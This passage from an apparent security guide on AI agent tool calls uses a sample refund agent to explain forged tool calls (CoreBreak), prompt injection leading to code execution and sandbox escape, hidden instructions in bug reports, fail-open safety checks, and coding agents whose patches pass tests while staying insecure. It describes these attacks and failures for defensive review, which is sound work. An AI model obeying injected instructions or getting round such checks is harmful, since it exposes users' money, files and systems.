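Suppose a staff member is reviewing a $150 refund on a $200 order. While the request waits, the agent refunds $100 on the same order in a second conversation. If the staff member then approves the request, the shop will have refunded $250 on a $200 order, even though each refund alone was less than the order's value. The program needs to check the total refunded on the order again when it pays. It must also block other refunds on that order between the check and the transfer, or two refunds could both pass the check before either changes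 the total.

Labels cause a similar problem. If the account in the request is "default card", the customer could change which card is the default after the staff member has looked at the request. The program should replace the label with a specific card before it asks for approval. A file path that passes through a symbolic link has the same weakness, because someone can later change where the link points.

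An approval can also remain valid after it is no longer needed. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a system that gives an agent time-limited permissions for one part of a task and withdraws them when that part ends. The shop could similarly make each approval valid for one refund and a limited time. The approval record would need to contain the customer, account and amount so that the payment function can compare them with the refund before making it.

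### CoreBreak: tool calls that no model made

At the 2026 Black Hat security conference, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented a set of flaws called CoreBreak. According to the trackr.live security blog post *CoreBreak*, the flaws affected agent software from Amazon, Google and Vercel and led to four entries in the public CVE list of known vulnerabilities. In all these products, an attacker could make a tool run without a genuine request from the model, but the missing check was different in each.

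Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs agents for customers through Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. A customer's program sends the conversation so far to the service's harness, the software that runs the agent's loop. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) describes a flaw in this harness. If the last message contained a tool call, the harness could run the tool without verifying that the model had written the call. The request therefore bypassed the model and every security control attached to it. The attacker had to be an authenticated user and could reach only the tools on that harness. AWS fixed the service by July 31, 2026, and customers did not have to change anything. The service now rejects a request whose final message contains a tool call from the caller.

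The shortcut exists so that an interrupted agent can resume after the model has requested a tool. It becomes dangerous when callers can write the history the agent resumes from. The service is built on Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit whose *Trusted Message History* still documents this behavior for Python and recommends building the history only from the application's own records.

If an application must accept history from outside, the advice is to remove tool calls from the end until the last message contains none. Removing a single message is not enough, because the message before it may also contain a tool call. trackr.live recommends rejecting the whole request where possible, which seems better because it doesn't need a loop that could be written incorrectly. A cleaned history may still contain forged tool results that mislead the model.

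Companies that built directly on the toolkit have to add this protection themselves. AWS takes responsibility for checking the structure of requests to its managed harness but leaves caller authorization and input validation to its customers.

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a framework for building agents, can pause a tool call until a person confirms it. According to Google's description in NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), an attacker who could insert or alter events in the session history could forge that confirmation. ADK did not check whether the tool belonged to the running agent, whether it required confirmation, or whether the confirmed arguments matched those in the original call. An attacker could therefore have used an approval for one refund to send a different amount to a different account.

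Google rated this flaw 9.3 out of 10 and scored it as requiring no privileges, but trackr.live points out that whether an attacker needs to log in depends on how the developer stores and exposes the session history. The post also describes a second route: when ADK resumed a paused run, it accepted tool calls inside events written by the user. Version 2.5.0 fixed both, and OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026) confirms that version as the fix for the forged confirmations.

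Vercel publishes packages that connect applications to the coding agents Codex and OpenCode. The agent runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment, and sends requests to a relay to run the application's tools outside the sandbox. The relay accepted a request from any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper script. Any program can put that text in its own command line, so the check did little to verify where a request came from. NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* and *CVE-2026-64651 Detail* describe the flaw in the Codex and OpenCode packages respectively. The Codex record gives the name of the OpenCode package, so someone who searches by package name could miss it.

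An attack on either package needed a Linux system, an active session with at least one outside tool, and untrusted code already running in the sandbox. That code could come from a malicious dependency or build script. The attacker could then use any tools the application provided, such as those for looking up secrets or deploying software. Vercel removed the command-line test. The relay now requires a short-lived, single-use authorization that matches the tool name and input of a request the model was observed to make.

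| Product | What it accepted | What the attacker needed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | a tool call in the caller's last message | an authenticated account | reject such calls before the agent's loop starts |
| Google ADK | a confirmation that might not match any real request | a way to alter the session history | version 2.5.0 |
| Vercel's Codex and OpenCode packages | a process with the right text in its command line | Linux, a session with outside tools, and code running in the sandbox | one-time authorization for an exact call, in versions 1.0.29 and 1.0.28 |

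It is unclear whether anyone has used these flaws in a real attack. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-61722 · Npm · @Ai-Sdk/Harness-Opencode* mentions real incidents involving the Codex package but gives no details, so the claim is hard to assess. The site trackr.live, which drafts its posts with AI and has a person review them, found no public evidence of attacks on any of the products.

trackr.live concludes that a program should refuse any tool call that it cannot trace to a specific model response. Vercel's repair does this, while the AWS repair only blocks one way of supplying a forged call. Tracing calls is worthwhile, but it cannot replace authorization. A model under the influence of indirect prompt injection makes requests that are perfectly traceable and still harmful.

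The refund agent doesn't have the AWS flaw, because `handle` builds the message list itself and `parse` reads only the model's reply. That could change if the shop let customers resume a conversation from a copy saved in their browser. With the check inside `issue_refund`, a forged call for $5,000 would still wait for a person to review it, but one for $90 could go straight through. Only the model judges whether a complaint deserves a refund, and the forged call would skip the model.

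### One central gate or a check in each tool

Developers disagree about where such checks belong. One option is a central gate that examines every tool call. AWS's *runtime security best practices* describes placing a gateway in front of an agent as its single entry point, so that the controls stay outside the agent's environment. A central gate is easy to review because all the rules are in one place. It can also compare calls, which helps enforce a limit on the total one customer receives through several tools.

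Some evidence suggests that central enforcement works. Rashidi reports on the Open Agent Passport, which checks each tool call against a policy before the tool runs. Under a strict policy, it reduced attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0% in its developers' own tests. The developers assumed that nobody had compromised the enforcement framework, and we can presumably learn little from these tests about calls that never reach the framework.

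A central gate gives no protection on a route that avoids it, such as `nightly_job`. It may also be too permissive with new tools. The refund agent's gate returns ALLOW for every tool except `issue_refund`. If the shop adds a tool that grants store credit, every path to that tool will go through `gate`, but `gate` will approve every request. A safer gate would refuse any tool missing from its list. If someone forgot to add a rule, the new tool would be blocked and a colleague would complain, but the shop wouldn't lose money.

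Alternatively, each tool, or the service behind it, can decide whether to allow a request. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* describes an AWS design in which sales and finance employees use the same agent, but the services that hold the data decide what each employee may see. This protects the data no matter which route a request takes through the agent.

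The service can make that decision only if it receives the identity of the person behind the request, which the refund agent's shared credentials do not give the payment provider. Separate checks can also become inconsistent, as the three display functions in gpt-researcher did. Tools that share a sink need particular care. If the store-credit tool also called `payments.send`, a check inside `issue_refund` would no longer dominate the payment, and the shop would have to move the check again, into a function that both tools call.

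For a payment or a deletion, the deciding check should be in the last function before the sink, where no caller can avoid it. A central gate is still useful for deciding which tools a conversation may use and for enforcing limits that span several tools. The two checks can conflict, for example if the gate allows refunds up to $100 but the payment function allows only $80. The program should then refuse any refund over $80, and the developers should find out which limit the shop intended.

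## How tools should handle hostile arguments

With `gate` inside `issue_refund`, no refund can skip the approval check, but the check still depends on the values it receives. `gate` requires human approval when `amount > 100`. A refund of −$500 is not above 100, so it goes through if the fraud score is low. The payment provider might then reject it, charge the customer $500, or do something else the shop didn't plan for.

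Bad argument handling accounts for most of the known vulnerabilities in MCP servers, which are programs that expose tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 53 reported vulnerabilities in 45 of these servers for *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. In 43 of them, a value from outside could reach a sensitive operation without an adequate check. Of these 43, 27 were command injections, 9 gave access to files outside the permitted folder, 3 made the server send requests to addresses it should not contact, 2 ran injected code and 2 altered database queries. These figures cover only reported vulnerabilities, and command injection may be the most common because people look for it first.

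### Four operations and their order

Developers often use "sanitizing" for several different operations, and a tool that performs one of them may still lack the others.

| Operation | What it does | Example in the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | turns text into a value of a definite type, or rejects it | the text "40.00" becomes 4,000 cents |
| Canonicalization | converts different spellings of the same thing into one standard form | a path with shortcuts and links becomes the file's real location |
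| Validation | tests a value against a rule | the amount is positive, and the order belongs to this customer |
| Escaping | marks characters so that an interpreter treats them as plain text | a "<" in a ticket appears as "<" in an HTML email |

A tool should parse an argument, canonicalize it, validate it, and finally escape it when passing it to an interpreter. Validation comes after canonicalization so that the check applies to the value the sink will use. If a tool checks a path and then follows a link in it, it may open a different file from the one it checked.

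Tools should escape arguments last because the correct escaping depends on the interpreter that receives them. Text that is safe inside an HTML page can still change a database query. Early escaping also damages ordinary data. If the program escapes the apostrophe in "O'Brien" on arrival, a later search may fail to match the customer's record.

The program should also parse each value only once and pass on the result. If `gate` stopped parsing "1,000" at the comma but the payment provider read the whole number, `gate` would approve a $1 refund and the shop would pay $1,000.

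Most tools declare their arguments in a JSON schema, a machine-readable description of field names and types. Checking a call against the schema mostly confirms that it has the right fields and types. Developers should also use the schema to set minimums and list permitted values, but these checks can't show whether order 512 belongs to the customer who is asking. A string that satisfies the schema can still be dangerous to the program that receives it.

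Weng and colleagues found 138 gaps in which a program ran an action the model proposed without checking that it was one of the actions on offer. The agent Goose, for example, accepted the names of tools it had not offered. Only 26 of these gaps were exploitable, but in 23 of those the missing check would have stopped or limited the attack.

### Commands and their options

Suppose the shop adds a tool that turns a customer's photo of a receipt into a PDF by running a program called `make_pdf`. A developer could write this in two ways:

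```
run_shell("make_pdf " + filename)             # unsafe
run_program(["make_pdf", "--", filename])     # no shell
```

The first version builds a line of text and passes it to a shell, a program that interprets text as commands. The shell can't distinguish the developer's part of the line from the file name, so a file name containing characters with a special meaning to the shell can start a second command. The second version starts `make_pdf` directly with a list of separate arguments, so the file name remains one argument whatever it contains.

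A repair that adds a check but keeps the shell call can look convincing. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem et al., 2026) describes a coding agent that had to fix a program that built a shell command from outside input. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but kept the shell call. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs. Across 1,030 runs of seven agent frameworks, the researchers confirmed 170 patches that passed the functional checks but were insecure. About a fifth of the 170 had an inadequate defense, as in this example, and nearly half left out a required one. All seven frameworks used GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, so newer agents may do better. Whoever wrote the patch, the reviewer needs to check whether the outside value still reaches a shell.

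Even with an argument list, many programs treat an argument that starts with a hyphen as an option. The `--` in the second version is a common marker for the end of the options, and `make_pdf` would treat everything after it as a file name.

The file-search tool in Google's Antigravity, a programming environment built around a coding agent, lacked this marker. *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how the tool passed the model's search pattern, unchecked, to a separate search program, which could read it as an option. One option runs another program on the files found, so a search could execute code. Instructions hidden in a downloaded source file were enough to trigger this.

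Antigravity's Secure Mode is supposed to run commands in a sandbox. It did not block the attack because Antigravity classed the search as a built-in tool and ran it before applying the restrictions on commands. This bypass path, of the kind described earlier, existed because the developers had sorted the tools by name and not by what they start. Lisichkin confirmed the flaw with Secure Mode on and automatic execution off. Google received the report on January 7, 2026, and marked the flaw as fixed on February 28.

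A similar defect affected mcp-server-git, which lets agents use the version-control program git. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, says that two of the server's tools passed arguments straight to git. Git could interpret some of them as options, including one that overwrites files. The repaired tools reject any argument that starts with a hyphen, then use git to check that the argument refers to a real version in the repository. The `--` marker alone would not have worked, because git treats what follows it as file names and these arguments were supposed to name versions. INCIBE lists 2025.12.17 as the repaired release, but GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), which was updated later, lists 2025.12.18, so the later release is the safer choice.

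The second check in that repair is more useful because it uses git to confirm that the argument is what the tool needs. The rule against hyphens excludes only one known way to misuse the argument.

### Allowlists, denylists and two penetration tests

An allowlist names the only values a program accepts. Whoever writes a denylist instead has to anticipate every dangerous value, which seems nearly impossible for shell commands. Rashidi reports on a study of 1,709 denylists from GitHub in which 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the class of bypass.

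An allowlist requires less foresight than a denylist, because its author only needs to know what the tool is for. Its omissions are also found quickly, as they are with a gate that refuses unlisted tools. But an allowlist can still be too broad, as one in a commercial product was.

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests that IBM researchers carried out in 2025 on proprietary agents. The first agent diagnosed bug reports on GitHub and proposed fixes, and it had a tool for running terminal commands. For security, the tool accepted only commands on an allowlist, banned certain options and disallowed redirection of input and output, but the testers still ran arbitrary code on the machine that hosted the agent.

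The allowlist named whole programs, and at least two of them could start other programs through little-known features. The developers had banned one such feature but missed a near equivalent. They had built the list from the commands that agents used most often in benchmark runs, removing those they considered dangerous. That is a reasonable way to find useful commands, but it doesn't reveal what else those commands can do. The tool also skipped the denylist once a command matched the allowlist, so a forbidden command could follow a permitted one.

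A safer design would allow specific operations instead of whole programs. The agent mostly needed to search for text and read parts of files, and each of these could be a separate tool with a few arguments that code can check. If an agent needs a terminal, the reviewer should assume that it can run anything and examine the sandbox instead. The sandbox here was also weak, since the testers could contact an outside server from inside it and read storage that held copies of other repositories. The existing monitoring did not flag this activity because it came from a trusted internal service.

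The agent also had a form of human approval, since it started work only after a developer tagged a bug report. The development team argued that whoever added the tag was consenting to "any and all actions performed by the agent". But GitHub's formatting lets a report contain text that does not appear on the displayed page, and the agent read the raw version, so a developer could approve a report without seeing the instructions hidden in it. The program could instead give the model only the text that the developer sees. It should also ask for approval of specific actions, because someone who agrees to have a bug report analyzed has not agreed to every command the analysis might run.

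The second system let users build their own agents. A user could define a tool with a JSON schema and Python code, then run it with any arguments from a debugging page. This bypassed the model and its safety training. The model offered little protection anyway. When the testers asked it for code that would give them remote access, it identified the code as potentially unsafe but still ran it.

Checking arguments could not have secured this tool, because its purpose was to run users' code. The environment around it lacked protection. It allowed unrestricted outgoing connections, contained certificates and details of internal services, and kept files from earlier sessions that a later user might read.

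The two tests show that a formal review process can miss such defects, but they are too few to show how common the defects are in commercial agents. The testers had the first agent's source code, but they believe a determined attacker could have learned much the same by using the product.

### File paths

`attach_receipt` joins the folder name "receipts/" to whatever path the model supplies. A path can contain steps that lead back up to a parent folder, so the tool can email any file that the agent is able to read. A first repair might look like this:

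```
RECEIPTS = "/shop/receipts"

tool attach_receipt(path):
    full = resolve(RECEIPTS + "/" + path)
    if not full.starts_with(RECEIPTS):  return "refused"
    return email.attach(open(full))
```

`resolve` canonicalizes the path by working out any steps to parent folders (`..`) and following symbolic links, which are entries that point to a file or folder elsewhere. The code correctly does this before comparing paths, but the comparison is wrong because it only checks whether the path starts with `/shop/receipts`. The path `/shop/receipts-internal/salaries.pdf` passes that check, although it is in a different folder.

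The Filesystem server, a reference implementation of the Model Context Protocol, could allow access to unintended files if the start of their path matched an allowed directory, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-53110 Detail*. Cymulate, the security company that found the flaw, reports that an attacker could list, read and write files outside the allowed directories. OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025) rates the flaw's severity 7.3 out of 10.

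OSV's *GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m* (2025) describes a second flaw, which let the same server follow a symbolic link inside an allowed folder to a file outside it. Cymulate warns that this could give an attacker full access to critical files and a way to run code. Version 2025.7.1 fixed both flaws. The project is partly meant to show developers how to write such servers, so a reviewer might reasonably check code copied from it for the same comparison.

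To fix this, the tool should resolve the path and then compare whole folder names, one level at a time. In the refund agent, `receipts-internal` would then no longer match `receipts`. If someone else can change files in the folder after the check, the tool also needs to refuse symbolic links when it opens the file.

Even a perfect comparison would leave a serious problem, because the folder contains every customer's receipts. A customer could receive someone else's receipt without the path ever leaving the folder. The refund agent has no need for paths at all, so the better repair is to remove them:

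```
tool attach_receipt(customer, order_id):      # dispatch sets customer from the login
    order = orders.find(order_id)
    if order is none or order.owner != customer:  return "refused"
    return email.attach(open(order.receipt_file))
```

The model can now only choose among orders, and the tool checks who owns the order. The file name comes from the shop's records, and the reviewer should find out how it got there. If a record stores the name of a file that a customer uploaded, it again contains an outsider's text. A coding agent can't avoid taking paths as arguments in this way, because its user expects it to open arbitrary files in a project, so it needs the folder comparison.

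### Database queries

Suppose the shop adds a tool that finds orders by email address. If the tool joins the address to the text of a query, the database receives one string and interprets all of it as SQL, its query language. Part of the address can then become part of the query. This is the same defect as the shell string, and the repair is similar:

```
db.query("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'")      # unsafe

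db.query("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ? AND owner = ?",
         [email, customer])
```

In the second version, the database receives the query and the values separately, so the values cannot change the query's structure. This prevents injection, but without the extra condition on `owner`, the tool would still look up any customer's orders for anyone who asked.

Query parameters can only replace values, so if the model chooses a column to sort by, the developer has to put the column's name into the query text and should take it from a short allowlist. Some agents let the model write entire queries. Parameters offer no protection there, so the database account must be unable to change data or read other customers' rows.

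### URLs, redirects and internal addresses

A tool that fetches web pages sends its requests from the agent's server, which can often reach addresses that an outsider can't, such as an internal administration page. In request forgery, an attacker gets the server to fetch such an address.

Khoj, the assistant whose dispatcher skipped an authorization check, has a web scraper that accepts internal addresses and has no allowlist. In the commit that added the scraper, its developers warned against enabling it in deployments with several users, but the program does not enforce that warning. Once an administrator enables the scraper, every user can use it through chat. Weng and colleagues used an ordinary account, without prompt injection, to fetch a page that was available only from the server itself.

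Developers who add a check may struggle to get it right. Shi and colleagues describe the MCP server Markdownify, which converts web pages to a simpler text format. At first it only checked that the URL was not empty. A later version accepted only web addresses and rejected private network addresses, but a user pointed out that these checks were minimal and shared the weaknesses of the project they came from. Of the 41 repairs in the study, 4 left the vulnerability exploitable.

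A more careful version would repeat its checks for every address it contacts:

```
function fetch(url):
    repeat at most 5 times:
        parts = parse_url(url)
        if parts.scheme != "https":            return "refused"
        if parts.host not in ALLOWED_HOSTS:    return "refused"
        address = look_up(parts.host)
        if not is_public(address):             return "refused"
        reply = request(parts, connect_to = address, follow_redirects = no)
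        if not reply.is_redirect:              return reply
        url = reply.new_url
    return "refused"
```

A permitted site can answer with a redirect to an internal address, so the function handles redirects itself and checks each one. It also looks up the host name's IP address only once, checks that address, and connects to it. If it looked up the name again when connecting, the name's owner could supply a different address.

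For the refund agent, `ALLOWED_HOSTS` could contain the tracking sites of the shop's delivery companies. An agent that has to browse the whole web can't have such a list, so it depends much more on the address check. For that agent, the network should also block connections from the fetching process to internal systems, in case `is_public` lets an internal address through.

### Amounts, accounts and owners

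An argument can be harmless to every interpreter and still cost the shop money. The version of `issue_refund` below adds the missing comparisons with the order and keeps the call to `gate` from the earlier repair:

```
tool issue_refund(customer, order_id, amount):    # dispatch sets customer from the login
    cents = to_cents(amount)                      # none unless plain dollars and cents
    order = orders.find(order_id)
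    if cents is none or order is none:            return "refused"
    if cents <= 0 or order.owner != customer:     return "refused"
    call = fixed_copy("issue_refund", customer, order.card, cents)
    if gate(call) != ALLOW:                       return "refused"
    with lock(order):
        if payments.refunded(order) + cents > order.paid:  return "refused"
        return payments.send(call.args)
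```

`to_cents` accepts only digits with an optional two-digit decimal part. An ordinary conversion to a number could let through NaN ("not a number"), a special value in many programming languages that some JSON parsers accept. Comparing NaN with 100 always gives false, so the original gate would treat it as a small refund. `to_cents` also returns a whole number of cents so that rounding errors can't accumulate.

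The check for a positive amount also protects the refund cap. If the payment provider recorded a refund of −$500, the total refunded on the order would fall by $500. The customer could then receive $500 more than they paid without exceeding the cap.

The model no longer chooses who receives a refund. `dispatch` discards any customer the model names and uses the one from the login, and the card comes from the order. The retry queue must keep that customer, because nobody is logged in when `nightly_job` runs. The checks return "refused" instead of raising an error, so the job doesn't retry an invalid refund every night.

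The change to cents creates a risk that some code will still treat the amount as dollars. `gate` must now compare the amount with 10,000, and the fraud service must read it as cents. If `payments.send` still read it as dollars, a $40 refund would pass every check and pay $4,000. A reviewer should therefore trace the unit as well as the value to the sink. `gate` still needs the total refunded on the order, because the contract requires approval when that total exceeds $100.

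### Warnings in tool descriptions

All of these repairs require access to the tool's code. Shi and colleagues found that a repair changed about 204 lines in three files on average. They propose writing security warnings into the tool's description, which the model reads before it chooses a tool. This is attractive when a company uses somebody else's MCP server and can't change its code.

Few tool descriptions contain such warnings. Shi and colleagues examined 1,856 tools from 100 servers and found that 65% of the descriptions stated only what the tool did, while 7% mentioned a security restriction.

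The SpellSmith system reads a tool's name, description and schema and estimates which arguments could carry hostile data into a sensitive operation. It then adds a warning about the risk to the description, along with rules about which requests to refuse. Before a call runs, SpellSmith prompts the model to reconsider the user's intent, the tool and the arguments, a step called reflection.

To test this, they wrote 792 malicious prompts based on the 53 vulnerabilities and gave them to GPT-4o. The prompts used ten known strategies for getting around a model's refusals. This is the share of attack attempts that succeeded:

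| Text added to the description | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| A general warning | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| A warning about the wrong vulnerability | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| A warning about the risk SpellSmith identified | 6.69% | 0.04% |

These are large reductions. Oddly, the warning about the wrong vulnerability (third row) worked more than twice as well as a correct but general one, and nearly as well as the specific one. Much of the effect may therefore come from making the model more suspicious, with the warning's accuracy adding little. Reflection alone also did better than the best warning alone.

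Such warnings may also make a model refuse legitimate requests, and the experiments did not measure how often that happened. A model that refused every request would have scored 0% in this table. Before adopting the warnings, the shop would need to test them on genuine tickets and count how many ordinary refunds they stopped.

The low rates are averages over many prompts, which suit random accidents, but an attacker can keep trying until one prompt works and then reuse it. Even in the best setting, one prompt in 792 (0.13%) had at least one successful attack. The GitHub assistant that Eykholt and colleagues tested made the search for a working prompt easier by explaining its failures in detail. An attacker could refine a prompt in a private repository before using it on a more valuable repository.

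A description also protects only the calls a model decides to make. It has no effect on the debugging page in the second penetration test, on a forged tool call like those in CoreBreak, or on `nightly_job`. The order check in `issue_refund` applies in all of these cases. Warnings are worth adding to a server that nobody at the company can repair, and they may reduce how many bad calls reach a good check. A reviewer should still record the missing check as a defect, because the tool will run any dangerous call it receives.

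### What a tool returns

Argument checks don't make a tool's output safe. `read_ticket` can receive a valid ticket number and return text that a fraudster wrote, which may influence the model's next call. For this reason, Eykholt and colleagues recommend treating tool responses, web pages and repository contents as untrusted.

In their GitHub assistant, one bad input could make later ones unreliable. When an error report did not match the code, the assistant often treated the report as correct. An attacker could write a false report with instructions for the assistant to edit its working copy until the code matched the report. From then on, the assistant's file-reading tool returned code that supported the false report. A read-only copy of the repository would have prevented this, because the assistant could still have compared the report with the original code.

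Some developers put labels around such text to mark it as data, not instructions. Weng and colleagues compared labeled and unlabeled prompts for three of their attacks. The label stopped one attack and made no difference to another. The third failed even without the label. Three attacks are a tiny sample, but the results give little reason to rely on labels where code could check the next call.

The tool can also return less text. A tracking tool that returns only "in transit", "delivered" or "lost" leaves no room for hidden instructions, unlike one that returns the delivery company's whole web page. The model also has less text that it could save in a note and read again next month. The shop would still have to decide how far to trust the delivery company, because a false "lost" could lead to a refund without any injected instruction.

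## When a fallback turns a failure into permission

The repaired `issue_refund` checks the order and the amount, but it still relies on a fraud score from an outside service. When that service doesn't respond, `risk` catches the error and returns 0, the score of a harmless refund. `gate` then treats the unscored refund as if the service had cleared it.

A fallback is what a program does instead when a step fails. A check fails open if the program allows the action when it cannot complete the check, and fails closed if the program blocks it. `risk` fails open, probably because its developer wanted refunds to continue during an outage.

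### Fallbacks that remove a check

The fallback in `risk` removes a check, whereas many fallbacks only reduce service. For example, if a delivery company's tracking site is down, the agent can tell the customer that it can't find the parcel and suggest trying later. Both kinds of fallback look similar in code because they catch an error and return something usable.

To tell them apart, a reviewer can ask whether the program would have allowed the action whatever answer the check had returned. Write $A(x, v)$ for "the program allows action $x$ when the check returns $v$", and $\bot$ for the absence of a valid answer. The fallback removes no check if

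$$A(x, \bot) \;\Rightarrow\; A(x, v) \text{ for every valid answer } v$$

A $40 refund fails this test because the agent pays it when the score is missing, but would have asked a person if the score were 0.9. A fallback to an old answer, such as last week's score or a saved note, needs the same test.

### Failures to trace at every gate

Developers often handle the exception and forget the other ways in which a check can fail to produce an answer. A reviewer should trace each of these through the code:

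| Failure | What the refund agent does |
|---|---|
| The check raises an error. | `risk` returns 0, so a small refund goes through. |
| The check times out. | The same happens if the connection has a time limit. Without one, the conversation hangs. |
| The reply is empty. | In JavaScript, `score > 0.8` is false, so a small refund goes through. In Python, the comparison raises an error and the refund joins the retry queue. |
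| The reply is unreadable, such as "high". | The result is the same as for an empty reply. |
| The policy is missing. | With an empty `POLICY`, the model decides refunds without the shop's rules. |
| The gate has no rule for the tool. | A new tool runs without approval unless its developer adds a check. |
| The approver is unavailable. | `ask_person` raises an error, and the nightly job asks again. |

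Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, handles an unavailable approver well. Users can write rules that require a person to approve certain tool calls, and according to Google's *Policy engine* guide, the program refuses those calls when it runs without a user present. According to the same guide, rules in a project's own folder have no effect, so a prohibition written there gives no protection.

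Gemini CLI's handling of a missing policy is riskier. Administrators can write rules that override everyone else's, and the program checks the security of the directory that holds them. If the directory fails that check, the program ignores the rules, according to another page of Google's *Policy engine*. Ignoring them guards against possible tampering by an outsider, but it also removes every prohibition they contained. It would be safer for the program to refuse to start.

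### Gemini CLI's policy enforcer

Gemini CLI also has an optional enforcer, which uses a language model to check whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. The model must return allow, deny or ask the user. Weng and colleagues found that five of the six return paths in this code allow the call. The enforcer returns ALLOW if the reply is empty, if it doesn't parse, or if the request to the model fails, so it can block a call only when the reply parses. When a tool has no policy, the enforcer has the model check the call against an empty one.

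Two guards later in the program would refuse the call if a checker's error reached them, but the enforcer catches every failure first and returns an ordinary ALLOW. A reviewer who read only those guards would wrongly conclude that the gate fails closed. One fix is to let the error pass through the enforcer to the guards. Another is to have the enforcer return a distinct "no verdict" value and have the guards refuse the call when they receive it.

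It is unclear whether Google has changed the enforcer since. Releasebot's *Gemini CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) covers releases up to version 0.64.0 (October 14, 2026) and lists no such change in recent months. Google has made related parts stricter. Version 0.59.0 made project-folder trust decisions fail closed, and Google's *Gemini CLI release notes* (2026) describe an earlier change that enforced folder trust when no user is present. Release notes can omit small fixes, so anyone who relies on the enforcer should read the source of the installed version.

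Cisco AI Defense's *Gemini CLI* documents a separate guard for the same agent, whose `fail_mode` setting can be open or closed. A setting is much easier to review than a return statement inside an error handler, but the sample configuration sets it to open, so the reviewer needs to check the value in use.

### STORM's approval by default

STORM, a research agent that writes long articles, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and requests either "Yes." or "No." with a reason. If the request raises an exception, STORM rejects the topic. Otherwise, as Weng and colleagues describe, it rejects only replies that begin with "No", in that exact capitalization, so any other reply lets the topic through, even one in an unexpected format.

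STORM therefore approves the topic if the model's reply is empty, is "no" in lowercase, or is a refusal to discuss the topic. Refusals are presumably most likely for the worst topics. The code should approve only "Yes." and reject everything else. That would sometimes reject a good topic because the model worded its answer differently, but the program could ask again.

### How common fail-open handling is

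Weng and colleagues counted 146 gaps that they call fail-open handling, at 128 call sites in 30 of the 40 systems they studied. These gaps include 57 (44%) of the 130 conditions judged "conflicting", meaning that the code permits what the contract forbids.

Many of the 146 have little to do with permission, because the category covers any program that substitutes a default for an invalid reply. JARVIS, for example, makes no tool call unless the model's reply contains "yes", so in the security sense its default fails closed.

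Only 23 of the gaps were technically exploitable, and the missing condition would have hindered the attack in just one of those. The screening excluded code that needs a non-default setting, so it probably left out Gemini CLI's optional enforcer. Even so, most fail-open handling seems to be a reliability problem, and a reviewer with limited time should start with the checks that guard high-risk actions.

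### Repairing the fraud check

If the risk service fails on 2% of requests, 200 of every 10,000 refunds go unscored. `gate` still sends the large ones to a person for approval but lets the rest through. If 1% of refunds are fraudulent and the failures are random, about two of the 200 are fraudulent, so the fallback hardly seems worth fixing.

The failures may not be random. An attacker who can overload the service, or who knows what makes it time out, can cause a failure just before requesting a refund. The chance of failure for that request then approaches 100%, while the monthly average failure rate barely changes.

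An attacker who can't cause a failure can keep sending requests until one occurs. If each request has an independent 2% chance of going unscored, the chance that at least one of $n$ requests does is $1 - 0.98^n$, or about 51% for 35 requests.

The repaired code gives a missing score its own verdict:

```
function gate(call, order):                     # returns ALLOW, REFUSE or HOLD
    if call.tool != "issue_refund":  return REFUSE
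    try:
        score = risk_service.score(call.args, time_limit = 5 seconds)
        if not is_number_between(score, 0, 1):  return HOLD
        total = payments.refunded(order) + call.args.cents
        if total <= 10000 and score <= 0.8:     return ALLOW
        answer = ask_person(call)
    on error:  return HOLD
    if answer == ALLOW:  return ALLOW
    return REFUSE

tool issue_refund(customer, order_id, amount):
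    ...                                         # order and amount checks, as before
    verdict = gate(call, order)
    if verdict == HOLD:
        held_refunds.add(customer, order_id, amount)
        return "waiting for review"
    if verdict != ALLOW:  return "refused"
    ...                                         # lock, refund cap and payment, as before
```

`HOLD` is a typed verdict, a value with one defined meaning that other code can't treat as a score. The payment runs only on `ALLOW`, so an unexpected verdict also blocks it. `gate` now compares the order's total refunds with $100, as the contract requires. That total could change before the payment, so the code inside the lock should recheck it and hold the refund if it has changed.

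During working hours, a job can resend each held refund through `issue_refund`, which repeats every check. The service will usually have recovered by then. If it hasn't, a member of staff could decide without a score, but only after the shop changes the contract, which requires one.

The tool returns "waiting for review" so that the model can give the customer the correct status. If it returned "refused", the model might send a message that the shop had rejected the claim. The shop also needs an alert when the queue grows, because `on error` catches programming mistakes as well as outages, and a bug in `gate` could hold every refund without anyone noticing.

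A timeout from the payment provider needs different handling, because the money may already have moved. `dispatch` puts such a refund in the retry queue, and `nightly_job` could then pay it a second time. Each refund should have an identifier that stays the same across retries, so the provider can recognize a repeat. The identifier would also stop the shop from paying two held copies of one refund.

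### The case for failing open

Developers may have good reasons to let a check fail open, since each check is one more thing that can break. If an action needs five independent services and each is available 99% of the time, all five are available only about 95% of the time.

On the figures above, holding 200 refunds delays about 198 genuine ones to stop two fraudulent ones. Failing closed also lets anyone who can take down the risk service stop the shop's refunds. Staff who face a long queue may approve everything in it or switch the check off, which would leave the shop less safe than if it had let a few refunds through.

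The argument for failing open works well for reads of public information. If a rate limiter breaks while the agent looks up the shop's opening hours, refusing the lookup protects nobody. An ownership check on a receipt should still fail closed, because the shop can't take the receipt back after a stranger has read it.

Reading a support ticket can bring hostile text into the conversation. If the scanner for hidden instructions times out, the program could let the agent read the ticket but remove `issue_refund` until the scan finishes. The customer would still get an answer, and the unscanned text couldn't lead to a refund.

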